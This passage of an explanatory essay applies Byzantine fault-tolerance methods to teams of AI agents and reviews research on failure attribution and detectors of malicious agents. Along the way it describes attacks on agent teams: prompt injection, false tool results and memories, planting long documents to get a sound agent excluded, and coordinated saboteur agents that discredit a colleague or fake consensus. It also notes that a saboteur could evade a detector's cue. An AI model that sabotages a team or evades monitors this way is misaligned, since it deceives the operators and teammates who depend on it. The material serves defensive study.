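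The refund team has such a spare if its five agents vote on releases and only one is faulty. Removing a sound agent would leave four members, one of them faulty, which is still within the bound. But the quorum would have to drop from four approvals to three, or the faulty member could block every release by itself.

Operators have to recalculate the quorum after every change in membership, and the right adjustment depends on whether the member who left was faulty. If it was, lowering the quorum by one is safe, because the overlap between any two quorums and the number of faulty members that could be in it both shrink by one. Lowering the quorum after a sound member leaves is riskier, because the overlap shrinks but the number of faulty members does not. An operator who is unsure whether the removed member was faulty can keep the old quorum for a while, but the group may then be unable to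 decide anything.

### Removing the accuser along with the accused

Cryptographers have developed a method of removing participants in pairs. They use it in secure multi-party computation, where several participants calculate something from their private data, such as the total of their salaries, without showing one another the data. Some participants may cheat, and it is often impossible to tell whether one participant sent a false value or the recipient is lying about what arrived.

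Earlier protocols checked for cheating after every step, which required a great deal of communication. Some tried to save effort by running a fast version first and switching to a slow, robust one when something went wrong, but then a single cheater could force everyone to use the slow version. Hirt, Maurer and Przydatek (2000), in *Efficient Secure Multi-party Computation*, proposed a technique called player elimination, for groups in which fewer than a third of the members cheat. The participants divide the calculation into segments and treat each one as follows:

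1. They carry out the segment with only light checks.
2. Each participant announces whether it noticed an inconsistency.
3. If anyone did, the group narrows the problem down to two participants, at least one of whom must be a cheater.
4. It removes both and repeats the segment.

Each failure removes two participants, at least one of them a cheater, so n − 2 remain with at most t − 1 cheaters among them. If the other was sound, removing the cheater adds two to the margin and removing the sound member subtracts one, which leaves the group one member further inside the bound. At most t segments can fail. Multiplications take the most work, and each segment contains at most roughly one nth of them. Since t is less than n/3, repeating the failed segments adds at most about a third to the work. In exchange, the number of values that participants send for each multiplication grows with n³, compared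 with n⁶ in the best earlier protocol with the same security.

The calculation still uses the data of sound participants who have been removed. Everyone hands over their data in encoded shares before the calculation starts, using a procedure that eliminates no one, and participants who have left still receive the result. A team of AI agents could borrow this idea by having each agent record its findings somewhere safe before any dispute arises. Coder A's discovery about the bank's refund limit would then remain available after coder A's removal.

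The method has two limits. The cheaters must stay the same, because an attacker who can abandon one participant and take over another can replace each cheater the group removes. The method also fails when cheaters make up between a third and a half of the group, because removals can leave enough participants to vote but too few to recover the group's intermediate results. Hirt and Nielsen explain in *Upper Bounds on the Communication Complexity of Optimally Resilient Cryptographic Multiparty Computation* that the group stores these results in shares, and at least t + 1 participants have to combine their shares to recover a result. With seven participants and two cheaters, recovery takes three participants, and removing two pairs leaves exactly three. With three cheaters, recovery takes four participants, but removing three pairs leaves only one. That last participant is certainly honest,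 and a vote of one satisfies the majority bound, but the group would have to restart the whole calculation.

*Efficient Multi-party Computation with Dispute Control* (Beerliová-Trubíniová and Hirt, 2006) solves this by keeping both parties to a dispute in the group. The group records the dispute publicly, and the two stop exchanging private messages. A participant who has no dispute with either can relay anything they need to send each other. This is the mildest form of pruning, since it cuts only one link.

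Dispute control eventually exposes cheaters. A sound participant can be in dispute only with cheaters, and there are at most t of them, so anyone with more than t disputes must be a cheater. Each cheater can therefore cause at most t + 1 disputes, and there can be at most t(t + 1) failures in the whole calculation. With seven participants and three cheaters, the group could have to repeat 12 segments, whereas player elimination would allow at most three failures. Beerliová-Trubíniová and Hirt divide the work into n² small segments (49 in this case), so the repeats never double the total. The group is interrupted more often, but it never loses a sound member.

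### Removing only members with proof against them

Under accountable consensus, a group removes members only when it has proof that they are faulty. Every member signs its votes cryptographically so that nobody else can forge them, and every decision comes with a certificate containing the signatures of a quorum of h of the n members. If two sound members hold certificates for conflicting decisions, they can compare them to find at least 2h − n members who signed both. A sound member never signs both, so the signatures prove that those members are faulty.

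Such accusations are almost never false. The definition in *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (Freitas de Souza, Kuznetsov and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2021) requires that nobody can feasibly construct a proof against a member that has followed the rules or merely crashed. However, the method catches only contradictory votes, so it produces no proof against a member that falls silent or sends nonsense.

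Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli built this kind of removal into ZLB, a blockchain, which is a payment record that many computers maintain together. Suppose nine computers keep the record, a decision needs six votes, and four of the nine collude to spend the same money twice. They sign one version of the record with two sound members and a conflicting version with two others. Both versions now have six signatures. ZLB then recovers in stages:

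1. Confirmation: members go on exchanging certificates after a decision, and the sound ones discover that two versions exist.
2. Trigger: once they hold proofs against f_d = 2h − n members, they stop any unfinished decision. Here f_d is 2 × 6 − 9 = 3, and the certificates convict all four colluders.
3. Exclusion: the remaining members ignore the accused and vote on whom to expel. This vote starts from a stricter threshold of seven out of nine and subtracts one for each member already proved guilty, so it needs three of the five sound members.
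4. Inclusion: in a separate vote, they choose four newcomers from a pool of candidates, drawing evenly on the lists that different members propose.
5. Reconciliation: they merge the two versions of the record. If the same money went to two people, the second payment comes out of a deposit that the colluders had to lodge beforehand.

The group starts expelling members once it has proof against three of them, the smallest number of colluders that could have caused a disagreement. It could start at the first proof, but Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prefer to wait, because three proofs show that a change of membership is necessary and allow the group to expel much of the coalition at once. Until the formal exclusion, the sound members disregard anyone they can prove guilty during a decision and reduce the quorum accordingly, but they readmit these members for the next decision.

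The group votes on exclusion and inclusion separately so that it does not accept newcomers on the recommendation of a member it is about to expel. Even if all four newcomers are colluders, the group is no worse off than before. It can repeat the process, and the bad candidates eventually run out because nobody may propose the same candidate twice in the same period. This works only if the pool contains enough honest candidates and the attacker does not corrupt new members faster than the group can expel old ones.

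Changing the membership is also risky while some members don't know about the change. In the example, two sound members still using the old list could complete another six-vote decision with the four colluders, while the other three sound members finish the exclusion. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that this cannot happen if the number of colluders is smaller than the sum of the two thresholds minus n. Here that limit is 6 + 7 − 9 = 4, so the group would be safe from old lists with three colluders but not with four. Freitas de Souza and colleagues protect against old lists by having members get new signing keys and destroy the old ones whenever the membership changes, so an attacker who later takes over former members cannot use them to form a quorum under the old membership.

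The attacks were hard to carry out in practice. *ZLB* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, tested coalitions of just under five-ninths of the group. Larger groups had fewer disagreements, because messages took longer to spread and the sound members had more time to notice contradictory signatures. When the colluders voted both ways under realistic network delays, they could barely cause a single disagreement.

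The value of proof shows up in the number of members a group needs. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli distinguish members that only send contradictory votes (d of them), members that only fail to contribute (q), and fully Byzantine members that may do anything (t). Agreement is possible if

n > 3t + d + 2q.

This formula counts a member that may do anything as three, but counts a member whose only fault is one the others can prove as one, because the group can ignore that member as soon as the proof appears.

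### Taking members out temporarily

Operators often restart a suspect from a clean copy instead of removing it for good. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, by Castro and Liskov, describes a system that periodically restarts every member, suspected or not. The system can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the members become faulty within any short period.

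A member cannot vote while it restarts, so the group needs spare members to cover for it. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, give the requirement for restarting k members at once as

n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1.

The two rules for quorums explain the 2k. The group has to reach its quorum without the f faulty members and the k restarting ones, so the quorum size h can be at most n − f − k. Any two quorums must overlap in more than f members, so 2h − n > f. Together these give n > 3f + 2k. The formula for ZLB gives the same result if restarting members are counted as failing to contribute. A group that tolerates two faults needs nine members instead of seven to restart one at a time, and 11 to restart two at a time.

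A sound member that restarts uses up two places of margin, while one that the operator wrongly removes for good uses up only one. Permanent removal lets the group lower its quorum, whereas a restarting member stays on the list, so the quorum doesn't change. The restarting member does come back, but an operator who restarts several suspects at once, thinking this safer than removing them, could halt the group. A group with a trusted counter needs fewer members. Sousa and colleagues needed only 2f + k + 1 for a firewall that protects equipment such as power grids.

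The system restarts a suspect only if f + 1 members accuse it, so the faulty members cannot force a restart by themselves. If f + 1 members are certain the suspect is faulty, the system restarts it immediately, because it already counts as one of the f faulty members and its absence doesn't reduce the group's fault tolerance any further. If some of the accusers only suspect it, the system waits for a reserved slot, so that no more than k non-faulty members are ever offline at the same time.

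Reserving those slots lengthens the routine cycle. In a group of nine that tolerates two faults and restarts one member at a time, a full cycle takes as long as 27 restarts, instead of nine without the reserved slots. If a restart takes two minutes, the cycle takes 54 minutes instead of 18, which gives an attacker 36 more minutes to take over a third member. With 11 members and two restarts at a time, the cycle would take 24 minutes.

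### What does not carry over to AI agents

The bounds apply to any group that votes, including a team of AI agents, but the methods that make removal safe depend on conditions that such teams rarely meet.

Accountable consensus relies on offences that can be proved from the messages themselves. Two contradictory signed votes prove an offence because a sound machine never signs both. A signature on coder A's payment code would prove that coder A wrote it but not that the code is wrong. Even contradictory answers prove little, since a sound agent may answer the same question differently on two occasions. The technique could still cover narrow, formal acts. For example, if the team's rules allow one vote per release, and the tester sends a signed approval to coder B and a signed rejection of the same release to the reviewer, the two messages together prove a breach. Most harmful behaviour by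 agents, such as inventing a software library or arguing for an inferior design, leaves no evidence of this kind, so such an agent takes up three places in the formula for ZLB instead of one.

Player elimination and dispute control assume that two sound members never end up in dispute, but two sound language-model agents easily could. For example, coder A and the tester may contradict each other because the planner gave them incompatible instructions. Removing both would leave three agents, including the faulty planner, and Byzantine agreement with one faulty member requires at least four. Counting disputes would not reliably identify the faulty agent either, because an agent that is right when most of the others are wrong would be in the most disputes.

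The largest difference is that a team whose agents all run on one model lacks the diversity that would help its members fail independently. A bound such as 3f + 1 is useful only if more than f members are unlikely to fail at the same time. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* assumes that machines fail independently and recommends giving each one a different implementation of the program, operating system, password and administrator. Sousa and colleagues make the same assumption and also rely on diversity to justify it.

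*The Six Sigma Agent* assumes that errors are independent across separate calls to a model, and calculates that a majority of five agents, each wrong 5% of the time, would be wrong only 0.11% of the time. Suppose that one of those five percentage points comes from a misconception that all the agents share. The majority would then be wrong at least 1% of the time, about nine times as often, and adding more agents would not bring the rate below 1%. The paper's system calls models from different companies, which should make shared errors less common, but models trained on similar text may still share misconceptions.

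Removal also achieves less when agents share errors. If a hidden instruction in a document fools one of seven agents running on the same model, it may well fool any of the others that read it, and removing the first agent to misbehave leaves six with the same weakness. To stay within the Byzantine bound when every agent on one model fails, a group of seven can have no more than two agents on any model, so it needs at least four models. Majority voting requires at least three.

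## How often the wrong agent is blamed

Whether removals keep a group within those bounds depends on how many of the accused agents are faulty. Researchers measure this for two tasks. In failure attribution, someone reads the record of a failed team's work to find out which agent caused the failure. In malicious-agent detection, a monitor watches a team at work and tries to identify members that an attacker has compromised. Detection is harder in one respect, because the monitor doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

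### Finding who caused a failure

Much of the research on attribution uses Who&When, a dataset introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams. Software assembled the team in 126 of the runs, and people designed it in the other 58. For each run, human annotators named the agent and step responsible for the earliest decisive error, meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

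Suppose the planner of the refund team tells coder A to expect amounts in dollars and coder B to send them in cents, and the tester misses the mismatch. The run would have succeeded if the tester had caught it, but the planner's mistake came first, so the planner is at fault under the rule. These judgements are often hard, and the annotators were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

In 2025, the best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the right agent 29.1% of the time in the automatically assembled teams and 12.0% in the others.

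Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested 12 models on part of Who&When. The short transcripts, from the automatically assembled teams, average nine steps, and the long ones average 29. The five commercial models achieved these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Right agent, short | Right agent, long | Right step, short | Right step, long |
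|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.67 | 82.14 | 50.79 | 35.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.90 | 78.57 | 46.03 | 39.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.14 | 67.86 | 42.86 | 28.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.08 | 67.86 | 52.38 | 35.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.90 | 57.14 | 50.79 | 25.00 |

Judging by the percentages, the test appears to have used only 63 short transcripts and 28 long ones, too few to justify reporting decimals. Opus 5 blamed the wrong agent in 21 of the short transcripts and five of the long ones. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is four transcripts. With so few cases, its true accuracy on long transcripts could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 92%.

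Opus 5 also often named the right agent but cited the wrong step. An answer counts as naming the right agent if it cites any step by that agent. Of the 23 long transcripts in which Opus 5 named the right agent, it found the right step in only 10. In the other 13, an operator who looked up the cited step before removing the agent would not have found the decisive mistake there.

The higher agent score on long transcripts probably doesn't mean they are easier to diagnose. Gemma 4B, a small open model, named the right agent in 61% of these transcripts but found the right step in only 7%. This suggests that a few agents account for most of the labels in those teams, so a model can score well by naming the agent most often at fault.

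### What models encode but do not say

A model's internal state may contain information about a transcript that its answer doesn't reflect. Zheng and colleagues tested this in seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state at the end of each step and estimate whether that step was the mistake. The probes identified the mistaken step more often than any of three prompting methods, in every model and on both sets of transcripts. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, accuracy on short transcripts was 47.6% with a probe and 14.3% with the best prompting method. Zheng and colleagues call this the "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

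They then tried to close the gap with a method called grafting. It identifies the parts of the model that tend to focus on the faulty step, picks a step by a vote among them, and feeds that choice into the parts that produce the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's step accuracy on short transcripts to 30.2%.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled transcripts from the same benchmark and the prompted models were not. A probe could learn patterns in the benchmark, such as where in a run the mistake usually occurs. This is more likely given that, with grafting, a model of only 0.5 billion parameters named the right agent in 61.9% of short transcripts, exactly as often as Opus 4.8. Zheng and colleagues did not probe Opus 5 or any other commercial model, so the gap may be smaller for those models.

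### Methods built for attribution

Several groups have trained models to identify the agent responsible for a failure. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as two linked networks, one of steps and one of agents. It judges each step by what came before and after it and by how the same agent behaved elsewhere in the run. On 790 test runs from TracerTraj, a collection of failed runs in programming, mathematics and general tasks, ASCon identified the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3% of the time.

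Those figures look better than Opus 5's, but ASCon had trained on 3,208 other runs from TracerTraj. When Jiang and colleagues applied it to all of Who&When without further training, it named the right agent in 45.7% of runs and the right step in 20.1%. In the same comparison, the rival method StepFinder (*StepFinder*, 2026) saw its accuracy at naming the right agent fall from 75.2% to 42.9%.

Other specialised models have the same weakness. *AgenTracer* presents an 8-billion-parameter tracer that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. But in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, it named the right agent in only 50.0% of runs, while a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did so in 58.7%. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (Li, Bei and colleagues, 2026) presents a small network that costs almost nothing to run. Its F1 score for agents, which combines precision and recall, was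 74.2 on the benchmark it was trained for and 37.9 on Who&When.

A specialised model seems more useful as an adviser. Adding ASCon's guesses to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompt raised agent accuracy on Who&When from 58.7% to 67.4%, and step accuracy from 22.3% to 43.5%. With this help, the model still blamed the wrong agent in about a third of the runs. An operator who buys such a tool should test it on their own team's failures before relying on it.

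### Doubts about the labels

Human annotators can be wrong about the cause of a failure, so some newer benchmarks use failures caused by deliberately inserted errors. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 such failed runs. One error was inserted into each of a set of successful runs, and only the runs that then failed were kept (*ReCast*, 2026). The agent at fault is therefore known, but inserted errors can leave traces that reveal it.

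*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such a trace in the benchmark's runs of an agent that plays text games. Models trained on the labels found the faulty step 99.7–100% of the time, 41 percentage points more often than GPT-4.1. They had learned to look for where the agent's reasoning stopped. When the researchers added more reasoning after the faulty step without changing the error, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. A saboteur that knew of such a cue could avoid it or plant it in another agent's work.

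Many failures may have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a check on 596 failed runs of simulated airline and retail tasks, which tested after every step whether the remaining correct actions could still achieve the goal. Some step made success impossible in only 66 runs. In the other 530, the agent could still have completed the task at any point but never did. Rules based only on a step's position in the run matched the conventional labels up to 96.4% of the time, but did about as well as chance on the 66 runs with a verified decisive step.

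Even when a mistake is easy to see, experts may disagree about which agent made it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 289 runs. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, and they disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept a solution that starts with code.

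The same researchers argue that poor scores on earlier benchmarks reflect problems with the benchmarks more than with the models. When they gave a model the same case several times, it proposed different culprits, which often matched different experts' views. This is a fair defence of the models, since a benchmark that permits only one answer marks other reasonable answers as wrong. But it also weakens the case for removing an agent. If nobody told the refund team whether to use dollars or cents, an investigator could reasonably blame the planner or either coder, and removing any one of them would be hard to justify. The researchers' own benchmark ranks steps by how many experts marked them, and an operator could similarly act only on mistakes that several independent reviewers identify.

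*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by replaying the run with the proposed repair and checking whether the team now succeeds, which avoids the dispute over labels. The repair need not address the earliest cause. This score is closer to what an operator needs to know, but the method only works if someone can recreate the run.

Attribution also concerns only a single mistake. Coder A may have caused today's failure and still be the more reliable of the two coders. A correct attribution is a reason to remove an agent only if it keeps causing failures, or if the mistake was so harmful that the operator cannot risk another.

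### Detecting a malicious agent at work

Detectors of malicious agents need a second measure besides recall. The false positive rate is the share of sound agents that a detector accuses.

Several detectors are graph-based, meaning that they treat a team as a network of agents joined by message links. G-Safeguard learns from attacked teams in which researchers have labelled the malicious agents. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, wanted a detector that needs no examples of attacks. BlindGuard trains only on normal teams, in these steps:

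1. It turns each agent's reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It adds the averages for the agent's neighbours and for the whole team.
3. It distorts some agents' numbers at random to imitate attackers, and learns to separate these from the rest.
4. In use, it gives the highest suspicion score to the agents that differ most from the others.

Miao and colleagues tested both detectors against prompt injection (instructions planted in an agent's input), false tool results and false memories. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a malicious agent above a sound one. Guessing would score 50%. G-Safeguard scored 94–100% and BlindGuard 60–94%. But G-Safeguard depended on being trained on the kind of attack it faced. A version trained on prompt injection scored only 60–64% against false memories, while BlindGuard scored 73–79%.

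Every team in these tests contained exactly three attackers, and the detectors always flagged the three most suspicious agents. An operator would rarely know the number of attackers. Under the same rule, a team with no attackers would lose three sound members every time.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes AcMAS, a detector that examines agents' activations instead of their messages. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes while producing a reply. AcMAS averages them over normal runs and flags an agent as rogue if its activations lie too far from that average. Calculating the average requires no examples of attacks, but the researchers used labelled attacks to set the cutoff.

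They compared AcMAS with both graph-based detectors on disguised prompt injections, manipulated tool results and false memories. In some teams the agents worked in coordinated rounds, and in others each agent worked at its own pace. The ranges cover five sets of tasks:

| Detector | Learns from | Recall, in rounds | False positive rate, in rounds | False positive rate, own pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
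| G-Safeguard | Labelled attacks | 78–82% | 20–26% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | Normal teams | 59–63% | 30–35% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | Normal teams, with a cut-off tuned on attacks | 93–95% | 4–6% | 5–7% |

In teams working at their own pace, as a coding team often would, graph-based detectors accused roughly half of the sound agents. AcMAS ran these rival detectors itself, and their results varied between runs with standard deviations of around 30 percentage points. It is still plausible that they do worse in such teams, since they expect messages to arrive in rounds.

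When Xu and colleagues built AcMAS's average from common-sense questions and then applied it to tasks that involved tools, it flagged every sound agent as faulty, a false positive rate of 100%. The rate was still 70% after they added 150 normal runs of the new task, and it took 300 to bring it down to 7%. They say that building a new average from scratch would take only 50–100 runs. An operator who gives a team a new kind of work would need to recalibrate AcMAS before trusting its results. AcMAS also requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell models over the internet don't normally provide.

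None of these results shows how a detector behaves when every agent in the team is sound. Miao and colleagues did not test such teams. Xu and colleagues did, because they varied the share of compromised agents from zero to 40%, but they report only averages across all their teams.

Some sound agents are probably more likely to be wrongly blamed than others. BlindGuard looks for agents that differ from the rest, and in a team with specialised roles the tester's reports will naturally differ from the coders' messages. AcMAS may flag an agent that has only read an attacker's messages, because these can shift its activations too.

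### Why precision is lower in use than in tests

A detector's precision depends on how common faulty agents are. Suppose that 5% of agents are faulty, and that a detector has a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 5%. Among 2,000 agents, 100 are faulty and the detector flags 75 of them. It also flags 5% of the 1,900 sound agents, or 95. Of the 170 flagged agents, 75 are faulty, a precision of about 44%.

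In general, if p is the share of agents that are faulty, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = pR / [pR + (1 − p)F].

The same detector looks very different depending on p:

| Share of agents that are faulty | Precision |
|---|---|
| 40% | 91% |
| 20% (one in a team of five) | 79% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 1% | 13% |

Precision measured on teams that always contain a saboteur overstates precision in use. In such a test, a large share of the agents are malicious, so many accusations are correct even if the detector is poor. In ordinary work most teams contain no saboteur, and every accusation in those teams is false. The detector from *Who's the Mole?* had this advantage because every team in the study contained a saboteur, yet 16% of the agents it accused in its best setting were sound. AcMAS would also be less precise where faulty agents are rare. With a recall of 95% and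 a false positive rate of 5%, its precision would be 50% if 5% of agents were faulty and 16% if 1% were.

Lowering the false positive rate improves precision much more than raising recall does. In the example with 5% faulty agents, raising recall to 100% would lift precision only from 44% to 51%. To reach 90% precision with the original recall, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.44% of sound agents, or roughly one in 230. None of the detectors in the comparison comes close to that rate.

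Repeated checks make false accusations more likely. If a detector checks five sound agents once, with a false positive rate of 5% for each, the chance that it accuses at least one is about 23%. Over ten rounds, the chance would be 92% if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because an agent that looks odd once is likely to look odd again, so the real figure would be lower. False alarms could still occur regularly in a long-running team. Requiring several suspicious rounds before an accusation would reduce them, but it would also give a real saboteur more time.

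Attribution scores have a similar bias. Every run in Who&When failed and has a labelled culprit, so a model that names one agent per run has a precision equal to its accuracy. Opus 5's precision was 71% across both sets of transcripts. In practice, some failures have causes outside the team, such as an outage at the bank. If one failure in four did, and the model still named an agent each time, its precision would fall to about 54%. *Who&When Pro* also starts from failed runs and, as *CatchBench* (2026) points out, does not test live prediction with a limit on false alarms. An operator can get a better estimate by running the detector or judge on the team's own successful runs and counting how many agents it flags.

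## False accusations and the cost of distrust

Agents on a team also accuse one another, sometimes wrongly. Distrust can harm the team even when no agent is removed, because an accused agent may undo good work and a wary one may refuse reasonable requests.

### Slow members that look dead

Members of a network can't easily tell a crashed member from a slow one, because neither answers. Distributed systems therefore use failure detectors, programs that suspect any member that doesn't answer within a set time. A short time limit finds crashes quickly, but it also makes the detector suspect members that are only busy or have a poor connection.

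A group can temporarily work around a suspected member or exclude it and continue without it. Urbán, Shnayderman and Schiper (2003), in *Comparison of Failure Detectors and Group Membership*, simulated an algorithm for each approach. Both algorithms deliver messages to all members in the same order and survive crashes of fewer than half the members. When nothing goes wrong, they exchange the same pattern of messages, so any difference in speed comes from how they handle crashes and suspicions.

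The algorithm that keeps suspects has one member coordinate each decision. If the others suspect the coordinator, the next member takes over, which adds about three message steps. The algorithm that excludes suspects draws up a new membership list after every suspicion, whoever the suspect is, which takes five steps. A wrongly excluded member then has to rejoin and catch up on what it missed.

To test wrong suspicions, the researchers ran the simulation with no crashes and had the detectors make brief mistakes at random. With three members and a light load, the system that excluded suspects worked only if each detector's mistakes were at least 50 milliseconds apart on average. The system that kept suspects still worked when they were 10 milliseconds apart. The two systems were equally fast only when the mistakes were at least 5,000 milliseconds apart. Three members watching one another need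 six detectors, so the group still had a wrong suspicion about every 0.8 seconds at that rate. The simulation assumed that each message occupied the network for one millisecond, and on a slower network the mistakes would have to be rarer.

Long after a real crash, exclusion had the advantage because the group no longer waited for dead members and could survive more crashes later. For example, if three of seven members have crashed, a group that has excluded them can lose one more, while a group that still counts all seven can't lose any. Just after a crash, however, the system that kept suspects was faster.

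Urbán and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, using a quick, error-prone detector to decide whom to work around and a slower, more careful one to decide whom to exclude. The refund team could similarly give coder A's next task to coder B after a few minutes of silence, but remove coder A only after a much longer silence. The simulation probably doesn't capture how mistakes cluster in practice, because the researchers assumed that detectors err independently, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

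### Accusers that are themselves at fault

Sometimes the slow member is the one making the accusation. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, investigated this problem after customers of their software reported that healthy machines kept dropping out of their groups. The software used SWIM, a method by which members of a large group check on one another:

1. Each member regularly sends a short message to another member and waits for a reply.
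2. If no reply comes, it asks several other members to try.
3. If they get no reply either, it announces that it suspects the silent member.
4. The suspect can deny the accusation. If the denial doesn't reach the accuser in time, the accuser declares the suspect dead.

An overloaded member processes replies late, so it suspects healthy members and then processes their denials late too. It also spreads its accusations to members that are working normally. In a test with 100 machines, overloading four led to hundreds of false alarms in which one healthy machine declared another dead. When the slowness comes and goes, the group may repeatedly drop and readmit a healthy member, and each change can trigger substantial repairs, such as moving data to other machines.

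Lifeguard makes three changes to SWIM. First, each member checks for signs that it is the slow one, such as several missing replies in a row, and if so gives the others up to nine times as long to answer. Second, an accuser waits much longer before declaring a suspect dead, but shortens the wait if other members independently report the same suspicion. With the settings used in the main test of 128 members, a lone accuser waits about 63 seconds. One confirmation cuts this to 37 seconds, two to 21 and three to about 10.5. Third, any member that contacts a suspect tells it about the accusation immediately, so it can respond sooner.

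In the main test, the researchers repeatedly paused between one and 32 of the members. Across all runs, Lifeguard reduced false alarms about healthy members from 339,002 to 5,193. Healthy members had raised only 1,326 of the original false alarms, so more than 99% came from paused members. Lifeguard reduced those 1,326 to 25. On its own, the change to the accuser's waiting time prevented 97% of the false alarms.

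The improvement slowed detection very little. The median time to detect a real failure stayed at about 12.4 seconds, and the 99th percentile rose from 17.0 to 17.9 seconds. With settings that favoured speed, Lifeguard detected failures about 45% faster than plain SWIM and cut false alarms between healthy members by 68%.

A tester agent that has lost its connection to the test database is much like an overloaded machine, because every coder's work will appear to fail. If it accuses both coders within a few minutes, the tester is more likely to be at fault. The operator could first have the tester run a program known to work, then ask another agent to reproduce the failure.

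### Getting sound members excluded

An attacker can exploit wrong suspicions. Rampart and SecureRing, two systems from the 1990s, were designed to keep a replicated service running despite Byzantine members. Both had to exclude faulty members to make progress, for example when the leader failed, and relied on failure detectors to identify them. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* argues that an attacker can use the detectors to remove non-faulty members. *Optimistic Asynchronous Atomic Broadcast* (Kursawe and Shoup, 2002) also notes that attacks on the failure detector can violate the safety of both systems.

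Suppose a service runs on four machines, A, B, C and D, and a decision needs three votes. The attack could go like this:

1. The attacker takes over D but lets it follow all the rules, so nobody has a reason to suspect it.
2. The attacker floods A's connection with traffic. A is working correctly, but its messages arrive late.
3. The detectors on the other machines time out, and the group excludes A.
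4. B, C and D lower the quorum from three votes to two, since otherwise D could block every decision by staying silent.
5. The attacker delays messages between B and C. D then votes for one decision with B and for a conflicting decision with C, and each decision has the two votes it needs.

The original group of four could have tolerated D indefinitely, but three members are too few to tolerate one Byzantine fault. In a group of seven with one compromised member, the attacker would have to get four sound members excluded to bring the group below the four needed to tolerate one fault. That may still be practical, because slowing a machine down is generally easier than taking it over.

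Longer time limits would make wrong exclusions rarer. But making them negligible would require very long limits, and if the leader really had crashed, the service would stop until the limit expired.

The system in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* avoids the attack by never excluding anyone. If enough members suspect the leader, another member takes over, but the old leader stays in the group and keeps its vote. A wrong suspicion therefore delays the group but can't lead to conflicting decisions. However, Kursawe and Shoup point out that if the timing mechanism works badly, the group may keep changing leaders indefinitely without doing anything useful. Their protocol makes some choices at random, so that neither safety nor liveness depends on timing.

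A team of AI agents that automatically removes any member that misses a deadline would be open to a similar attack. An attacker might be able to make coder A late just by planting a very long document where coder A will read it, without access to the network.

### Discrediting an agent in conversation

Language-model agents can also attack a colleague's credibility directly. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this targeted suppression in *GroupGuard*. Two saboteurs choose one sound agent and challenge it in every round, whether or not it is right. Their instructions tell them to cite impressive-sounding reports and experts, hint that the target is unprofessional, and praise everyone else, even for mediocre ideas. They also argue for a particular wrong answer. The aim is to make whoever takes the final decision ignore the target.

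The researchers tested teams of five agents, two of them saboteurs, which discussed each problem for up to three rounds. For comparison, they also had two saboteurs insert false facts without coordinating. They tested two other coordinated attacks as well. In false consensus, the saboteurs endorse each other to make a wrong answer look settled. In group exclusion, they reject everything the other three propose. The table shows how often each attack led the team to a wrong answer, in per cent, averaged over five sets of 100 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and programming:

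| Attack | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts, no coordination | 31.6 | 32.4 | 47.4 |
| Targeted suppression | 42.8 | 50.6 | 47.8 |
| False consensus | 46.4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| Group exclusion | 43.8 | 43.8 | 54.4 |

Targeted suppression misled the teams in roughly half of cases, but it was slightly less effective than false consensus with every model. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer may therefore do better to fake agreement than to discredit an opponent. Suppression would be more useful against an agent whose warnings matter later, such as the refund team's reviewer. The figures are rough, since suppression succeeded with DeepSeek 42.8% of the time in the table but 57.2% in a second comparison with what appears to be the same set-up.

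The saboteurs argued for a wrong answer while attacking their target, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the accusations. The team also couldn't vote to expel the target, so it remains unclear how often such attacks would get a reliable agent removed.

The GroupGuard defence tries to identify the accusers. An auditor agent labels each message as support, a challenge or plain information. It treats an agent as a victim if the agent receives far more challenges than average, the share of support among the messages it receives drops sharply, and the challenges come from only a few sources. The auditor then asks the suspected accusers trick questions. For example, it asks what they would do if a colleague found a bug in their code, and the most suspicious answer is to organise allies to defend the code. If the answers confirm the suspicion, the system cuts the accuser's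 outgoing links.

Tao and colleagues set the threshold for "far more than average" at two standard deviations. As described, this condition can't be met in a team of five, because one value out of five can never be more than two standard deviations above the average of all five. Raising the threshold to three or four barely changed the accuracy, so other parts of the system were probably responsible for it.

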